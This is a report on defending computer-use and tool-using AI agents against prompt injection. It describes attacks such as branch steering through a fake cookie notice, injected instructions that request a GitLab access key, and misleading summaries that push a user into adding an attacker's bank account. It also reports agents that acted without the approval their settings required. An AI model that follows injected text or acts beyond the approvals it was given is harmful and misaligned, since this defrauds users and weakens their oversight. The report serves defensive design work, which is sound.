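Some services have no tools for agents, so an agent must look at the screen and click as a person would. A click can do anything from closing a cookie notice to confirming a bank transfer, depending on where it lands. The planning model also isn't shown the screen, so its plan has to cover whatever might appear there.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model writes a program with many branches, such as "if a cookie notice appears, close it". A quarantined model identifies what is on the screen, and the interpreter runs the matching branch. These plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo plans.

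The approach works, but the agent completes considerably fewer tasks and uses more tokens. Without isolation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 109 tasks in the OSWorld benchmark. Under the plan-first design, with Claude operating the screen, the agent completed 28% of those tasks on the first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts. The design used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used almost 30 times as many, because it sent the planning model the whole history at every step.

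An attacker can also exploit the branches. Foerster and colleagues describe *branch steering*, in which the attacker changes what the quarantined model reports, without adding a new instruction, so that the program takes a harmful branch. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already included a step for dealing with cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. They tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and having a second model confirm what was there, but versions of the attack got past both defences.

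Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, respond with a system called COBRA. Before the agent sees the screen, COBRA gives each branch a list of permitted websites, operations and values. It then checks the requests that leave the computer, because a request to a website reveals more about what the agent is doing than a click does. A branch for closing a cookie notice might allow contact with the current site but no others.

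On COBRA's own benchmark of 199 attack cases, no attack succeeded against it. On the 74 cases that other agents could also run, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent and 89.5% against a plan-first agent without COBRA's limits. COBRA completed 97% as many harmless tasks as the plan-first agent. However, an attack counted as successful only if the harmful action broke the limits in force at that point, so an attack that stayed within badly chosen limits would not have counted. COBRA blocks exactly the actions that break those limits, so the zero success rate mainly shows that its checks work as designed.

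Tests on other researchers' benchmarks reveal more about what COBRA needs. In one test, COBRA had only a list of permitted websites, and all 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded. For example, the user asked the agent to comment on a GitLab issue, and the injected instruction made it request a new access key for a code repository on the same site. When COBRA also had an approved description of each site's operations, it blocked all 14. Website owners may have little reason to publish such descriptions. A program that Zingrillo and colleagues wrote to generate them found every necessary operation for only 18 of 25 tasks.

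COBRA also makes strong models less useful. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51% of the tasks in a version of OSWorld without COBRA, but 39% under COBRA, with up to five attempts at each task. Zingrillo and colleagues report that a small model improved from 24% to 37% under COBRA, but in that comparison GPT-5 wrote the plan for COBRA.

If a shop's checkout request lists only the items, COBRA has to read the total from the screen, where it may mistake a false price in an advertisement or customer review for the shop's own. COBRA also can't judge the meaning of free text or detect what a dishonest server does after receiving a valid request.

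### Agents with memory and agents that work together

A label must also last as long as the data. Suppose the assistant saves a note from Northfield's email on Monday and uses it to prepare a payment on Tuesday. If the label disappears when Monday's task ends, the untrusted text looks like the assistant's own knowledge. *SPA* (2026) extends plan-first information-flow control to agents that keep data between requests, and turns AgentDojo into a test with several requests in a row.

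The sub-agent poses a similar problem because it can't tell the manager's instructions from the email's text if the assistant mixes them in one message. Zhou and Zhang describe a multi-agent version of CaMeL that sends instructions and data through separate channels, so the data never reaches the receiving agent's planning model as instructions.

These designs come largely from research laboratories, and the evidence for them comes from benchmarks. When Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain, OpenAI's agent toolkit and OpenHands, the attack success rate stayed around 1%, but they used AgentDojo's tasks and simulated services, not a company's everyday work. Ilia Shumailov, who co-wrote the CaMeL paper and both papers on screen-operating agents, now works at AI Sequrity Company, so he may have a commercial interest in the approach.

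Progent is probably the easiest of these systems for the manager's company to add, because it sits between an existing agent and its tools. CaMeL and FIDES require changes to how the agent works. The company would also have to label its data and route every tool through the new software.

### Work that has to depend on a stranger's text

Invoices, customer complaints and colleagues' task lists are supposed to affect what an agent does, so designers allow exceptions to these restrictions. *Endorsement* lets a less trusted value take part in a decision that normally needs trusted data. *Declassification* lets restricted data go to someone who could not otherwise receive it. If the company configures FIDES to accept amounts from emails, it endorses every amount that anyone sends, and the exception then sets the limit on what an attacker can do.

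FIDES can make an exception for very short answers. The planning model might query the quarantined model about whether an email contains an invoice and receive only "yes" or "no". Costa and colleagues reason that one such answer is unlikely to carry an injected instruction, so a policy may accept it. They left this feature out of their tests, so the absence of successful attacks is not evidence that it is safe.

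Even a one-bit answer can do great harm. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a source that answers yes or no when asked whether a confidential draft is approved for release, and that answer decides whether the draft leaves the company. An attacker has more options when the assistant relies on several such answers. If its next steps depend on 20 yes-or-no questions about an email, the email's author can choose among 2^20, or about a million, combinations of answers.

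Some newer systems look for another way to finish a blocked task before making an exception. Zhou and Zhang describe Prudentia, which uses policies and labels to guide the plan, and APPA, which moves some work into isolated branches. For a disputed invoice, the assistant might be able to use the company's own delivery record instead of the supplier's claim about what arrived. This helps only when the company has a trusted record.

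### When the labels are wrong

The checks are exact, but a person or a program has to supply the labels. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change her password if she has a suspicious transaction. In Costa and colleagues' tests, the agent judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password. FIDES allowed this because the agent had looked only at amounts and dates, which carried a trusted label, and had not opened the untrusted description. But a stranger who sends money chooses the amount, so an attacker could have triggered the password change without writing any text.

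The company could easily make the same mistake with its vendor register. If suppliers can update their own bank details through a website, the register contains whatever they type there. Labelling the entire register as trusted would mean treating any account number a supplier enters as approved.

Descriptions of tools can also be wrong. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service without any change to its name or arguments. A policy that relies on the old description would still allow it. They propose *effect contracts*, which list the resources a tool may use, the data it may send and the changes it may make. Someone must keep these lists up to date, and a contract that omits an effect makes the tool look safer than it is.

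### Information that carries no authority

Labelling text as trusted or untrusted is too crude for much of an agent's work. Zhou and Zhang argue that a source can inform a decision without having authority to change what the agent may do. In their example, a user authorizes an agent to send a report to a partner. The agent can use a company directory to identify the partner as Alice. If a document it reads contains an instruction to copy in Bob as well, that instruction is a proposal to share the report more widely, and the document has no authority to approve it.

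The company can apply this distinction to each part of a payment:

| Decision | What the supplier's email may contribute | What settles the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Which invoice to consider | The invoice number | The company's list of open orders |
| How much to pay | A claimed amount | The purchase order and the delivery record |
| Which account to pay | Nothing | The vendor register |
| Whether to add or change an account | A request to look into it | A person who has authority over the register |

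The email still prompts the assistant to look for an unpaid order. But the $4,900 invoice now fails because the purchase order is for $490, and the second copy of a paid invoice fails because the order is no longer open. If Northfield adds a genuine charge that nobody expected, the assistant can't decide by itself whether to pay it.

An approved rule can also lose its meaning on the way to the service that enforces it. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a policy correctly says that the agent may send one summary to Alice. The system then turns this into a credential for sending mail, without the limits on content and recipient. The mail service checks the credential correctly and lets the agent write to Bob. To prevent this, the company needs

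effects that the controls allow ⊆ effects that the approved policy allows.

The same condition suggests a better way to test these systems. Zhou and Zhang say tests should count not only successful attacks but also the unauthorized effects that remain possible, whether or not any attack produced them. Suppose the company tries 500 attacks on two assistants and all of them fail, giving both an attack success rate of zero. The first assistant can pay only the 40 accounts in the register, while the second can pay any account but its model happened to resist the attacks. A single new attack could still empty the company's account through the second assistant.

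A tester could list what each of the assistant's tools can do under the current rules, then mark everything the manager never authorized. This takes longer than running a benchmark and depends on accurate descriptions of the tools, but it would reveal permissions that no attacker has tried to use yet.

### Misleading text that reaches the user

Restrictions on tools leave the assistant's replies largely unprotected. FIDES treats an answer to the user as harmless by default, and Progent doesn't cover attacks that change only what the agent writes. An email can therefore still affect a summary. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, in which case the manager might never learn that Northfield had complained.

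A false summary can also get her to do what the software would refuse. Suppose the policy blocks a payment to the attacker's account, and the assistant tells her: "Northfield has moved to a new bank. Please add its new account to the register so that I can pay this invoice." This claim comes from the attacker's email, but she reads it in her assistant's words. If she adds the account, the next payment will pass every check.

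FIDES could also apply its policies to replies, but a strict rule against untrusted text would prevent the assistant from summarising any email. A more practical design would show the manager which sentences came from the supplier and keep them separate from the assistant's own findings, though she would still have to decide whether to believe what the supplier wrote.

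## Asking the user to approve an action

When the assistant asks the manager to add Northfield's "new" account to the vendor register, the software has no further checks to apply. Only a person with authority over the register may change it, so her answer decides whether the account is added. An approval step like this is useful only if she can see what she is agreeing to and the system then does only that.

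### When to ask

An approval is worth the user's time when an action is hard to undo, when it would give the assistant more authority than it has, or when an important detail comes from a source the user has no reason to trust. For example, a payment is hard to undo, but a draft payment is easy to delete. If Northfield's email is the only evidence for a $60 delivery charge, no rule can settle whether the charge is owed, so a person should decide.

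Giving the agent access to the warehouse system would widen its grant. Zhou and Zhang suggest first letting an agent explore with limited access and look for a way to do the job within its current grant. It should ask for more access only if it can't find one.

They also point out that a decision that takes several tool calls doesn't need a new approval for each one. Once the manager has approved a payment, the assistant doesn't need to ask again before looking up the invoice. Some actions should never trigger an approval prompt. If the company pays only accounts in the register, the payment service should refuse any other account, because a prompt would give an attacker a chance to persuade the manager to approve the payment.

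### What the manager needs to see

"Pay Northfield's invoice?" leaves out the amount and the account, which are the details an attacker would most like to change. For the false $4,900 invoice, a better prompt would contain the following:

| What to show | Example | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action | Pay $4,900 from the operating account to Northfield's account ending 2217 | The request that the payment service would carry out |
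| The evidence | The purchase order is for $490; the supplier's email claims $4,900 | The company's records, and the email with its source marked |
| What "yes" allows | This payment only, within the next ten minutes | The approval service |
| Whether she can undo it | Not once the order has gone to the bank | The company's description of the payment tool |
| A less risky alternative | Pay $490 now and query the rest | The company's payment policy |

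Ordinary software, rather than the assistant, should fill in these details, because an email can cause the assistant to write something that misleads the manager. The assistant's explanation can still appear underneath, labeled as the assistant's.

Where the user answers also matters, because an assistant that operates her browser might be able to click "approve" itself. South recommends Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard that lets an agent pause while the user receives the request on a separate trusted device, such as her phone.

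### When the approved action and the executed action differ

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 public security advisories about flaws that vendors have since fixed. The flaws were in three products: OpenClaw, an open-source agent; Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent; and Claude Code. In 12 cases, the approval didn't cover what the product executed, even though nothing had changed between approval and execution. In the other five, the approval remained in effect after the facts it was based on had changed.

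The table groups the advisories by type and gives an invented equivalent for the invoice assistant.

| What went wrong | Advisories | Equivalent for a payment |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt left out part of the command | 2 | The manager sees the supplier's name but not the account number |
| The product ran a different program or used different arguments | 4 | Her approval of $490 also allows $4,900 |
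| The product acted on another machine, in another folder or with other settings | 4 | The money leaves a different company account |
| Trust in one plugin version or folder extended to another | 2 | Her approval of one invoice covers another with the same number |
| Something changed after the approval | 5 | Northfield's bank details change after she says yes |

The five later changes were a rewritten script, an edited configuration entry, a program name that came to refer to a different program, a redirected folder link, and a policy that became stricter while an action was waiting.

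Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw. Projects differ in how many flaws they find and publish, so this count doesn't show that OpenClaw is less safe than the other two. The advisories also don't measure how often approvals fail in practice. Santos-Grueiro set the selection rules before reading the advisories and left out four debatable cases.

Each fix added a check of one fact. Most of these facts were in the request or the permission, so carefully comparing the two would have caught the problem. Three were in neither: what a script contained, which program a name referred to, and where a folder link pointed. A designer has to think of such facts in advance, because the request looks the same after they change.

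### What agent toolkits recheck

Many developers use the approval step in a software development kit (SDK) instead of writing their own. Santos-Grueiro examined how three SDKs connect a person's answer to the action that follows.

| Toolkit | How it matches an approval to an action | What it rechecks before running the action |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain 1.4.4 | By position, so the first answer applies to the first waiting call | Neither the approval policy nor outside facts |
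| OpenHands SDK 1.47.0 | One confirmation releases every waiting action | Neither the approval policy nor outside facts |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | By the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments | That the decision belongs to this call with these arguments |

OpenAI's toolkit would detect a changed amount. But if Northfield corrects its invoice after the manager approves, the arguments keep the same fingerprint, so this check would not detect the correction. The documentation for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, doesn't state what a one-time approval covers.

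Santos-Grueiro tested the gap in LangChain by changing the approval or the facts behind it while a call was waiting for an answer. Five models attempted five tasks each, and 23 of the 25 runs got as far as a waiting call. The agents requested 28 changes in these calls, and LangChain carried out all of them, although none still had valid approval. With the CommitGate check added, the system refused all 28.

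The changes were scripted, so 28 out of 28 doesn't estimate how often this happens. It does show that a better model wouldn't solve the problem, because LangChain runs the call as soon as the approval arrives, without giving the model another turn to notice that something has changed.

### Binding an approval to one payment

To prevent these mismatches, the company can tie each approval to one exact operation. It needs a *digest*, a short value that a program computes from a piece of text and that changes if anyone alters the text. Suppose the assistant wants to pay $490 for Northfield's invoice 318:

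1. The payment service describes the payment in a fixed format: the paying account, the receiving account, the amount, the currency, and the invoice number and version. The format has to be fixed because "490" and "490.00" would give different digests.
2. The service computes the digest of this description.
3. The manager's phone displays the same description, and she approves it.
4. The approval service signs a record that contains the digest, her identity, an expiry time ten minutes away and a number that works only once.
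5. Before paying, the payment service describes the payment again, using the request it is about to carry out and the current invoice version. It computes a new digest and compares it with the signed one.
6. As with a reservation, the service checks the expiry time and the single-use number, and marks the number as used in the same step as the payment. In that step it also checks that her approval is still in force.

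If the assistant changes the amount to $4,900, the digests differ and the service refuses. It also refuses if Northfield has corrected the invoice or if the assistant tries to reuse the approval.

The digest protects only the details included in the payment description, so if the description leaves out the paying account, the user's approval would be valid for a payment from any account. The system must also use the same description for the display and the digest, or it could show the user one payment and bind the approval to another. These measures don't prevent the user from approving a false invoice that the system has described accurately.

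Some existing designs work similarly. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, in which the user approves a standardized description of an operation, and a separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the matching operation. South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which a shopper's instruction becomes a signed "Intent Mandate" and her approval of a specific purchase becomes a signed "Cart Mandate". For tasks she has authorized in advance, the agent can create the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase meets her conditions exactly. Nobody then reviews the individual purchase, so her protection depends on how narrow those conditions are.

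### Do people stop reading the prompts?

Bucci and colleagues' cautious user, who ended up clicking OK without thinking, had what South calls *consent fatigue*. In the OpenID Foundation's white paper, South warns that one person might have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day. South also notes that the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI, which approving every action can't provide at that scale. The white paper includes no measurements of consent fatigue.

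*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested approvals with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and arranging a trip. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

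One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the user for approval. People in a third group first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Every action | Model chooses what to ask | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
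| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unnecessary actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about an unnecessary action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who got the most prompts approved the fewest unnecessary actions, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the simplest version of the fatigue argument. However, they made only 18 decisions, at about eight seconds each, so the study can't show what happens after weeks of prompts. It does show that people approve many actions they never asked for even when the prompts are new to them. When the model selected all seven unnecessary actions for review, people still approved nearly half of them.

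Some of these approvals were probably sensible. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which a real traveller might welcome. Letting it read private messages is harder to explain, yet 35% of those asked agreed to this in the group that judged every action, as did 74% of those asked in the group with its own rules.

The approval rates aren't fully comparable, because people with their own rules saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask". Yan also recruited extra participants for that group after the initial random assignment. The group blocked less than the people who judged every action, and this difference remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the model-review group did not. Participants risked no real money or data, and no attacker was trying to mislead them.

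### What standing rules give up

Many designers respond to fatigue by showing fewer prompts and basing them on consequences, such as spending or deleting, rather than on technical tool names. *Standing rules* settle routine cases in advance. In Yan's study, rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11. The time saved was too small to distinguish from chance once the time spent writing rules was included, though Yan expects the saving to grow with more actions per day.

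The rules protected people poorly because few of them allowed or blocked an action outright. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead in this group, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants approved the other 133 when asked.

Even when a rule does settle a decision, someone has to work out which tools it covers. Yan had a model sort tools by consequence from their descriptions, on a test set with many deliberately difficult cases. A simulated "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked. When the system asked the user about uncertain cases, the share it missed fell to 11%, but the share of harmless tools it blocked or asked about rose from 4% to 7%. The model also classified each tool as a whole, so it couldn't distinguish a $5 payment from a $5,000 one.

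A standing rule can also become broader than the user intended. At least three of the OpenClaw advisories involved reusable approvals that had lost a limit on, for example, the command's arguments, its folder or the machine it could run on. Santos-Grueiro accepts "Allow Always" rules if the system records their full scope and checks every action against it.

Rules can also be hard to withdraw. In the permission system that Sharma and Grossman describe in *AC4A* (2026), two rules may cover the same access, and removing one leaves the other in force. If the manager deletes a rule allowing payments to Northfield, an older rule allowing payments to all registered suppliers might still permit them.

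Commercial products give users few options between constant prompts and letting a model decide. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission and offered no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking.

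For the invoice assistant, narrow rules about facts that software can check are probably better than broad categories. The company could allow a payment when the account comes from the register and the amount matches an open purchase order with a delivery record. It could forbid the assistant from editing the register and have it ask the manager about everything else. If 46 of the day's 50 invoices match, she gets four prompts instead of 50, each with something specific to investigate. But nobody looks at the other 46, so an attacker who can falsify a delivery record, or an employee who creates a false order, would never trigger a prompt.

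### Signs that approval has stopped working

A manager who approves almost every request may have stopped reading them, or almost all of them may be legitimate. If ten of 1,000 requests are bad and she approves all 1,000, she is right 99% of the time but stops none of the bad ones. To find out whether she is reading the requests, the company can slip in test requests with a wrong amount or account, set up so that no money moves, and count how many she refuses.

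Users' reports of feeling in control don't reliably show how well they block unnecessary actions. Yan's participants reported a high degree of control in all three groups, although the groups blocked very different shares of these actions.

The settings screen can also be misleading. Michael and Roesner found that Claude sometimes acted without asking even when a permission was set to "Needs approval". It once created an email draft and later explained that it had inferred permission from the user's request. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to permanently withdraw access to a folder, and an old session still had access when they reopened it. Both products may have changed since.

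The company should investigate if it notices any of the following:

- The manager answers faster than anyone could read the prompt.
- The prompt shows a tool's name or the assistant's summary but leaves out the account, the amount or another argument.
- The payment service has a record of a payment that needed approval but has no matching approval, or has two payments for one approval.
- A test payment still goes through after someone changes the invoice, withdraws the approval or lets it expire.
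- The number of standing rules keeps growing, and nobody can say which of them would allow a given payment.
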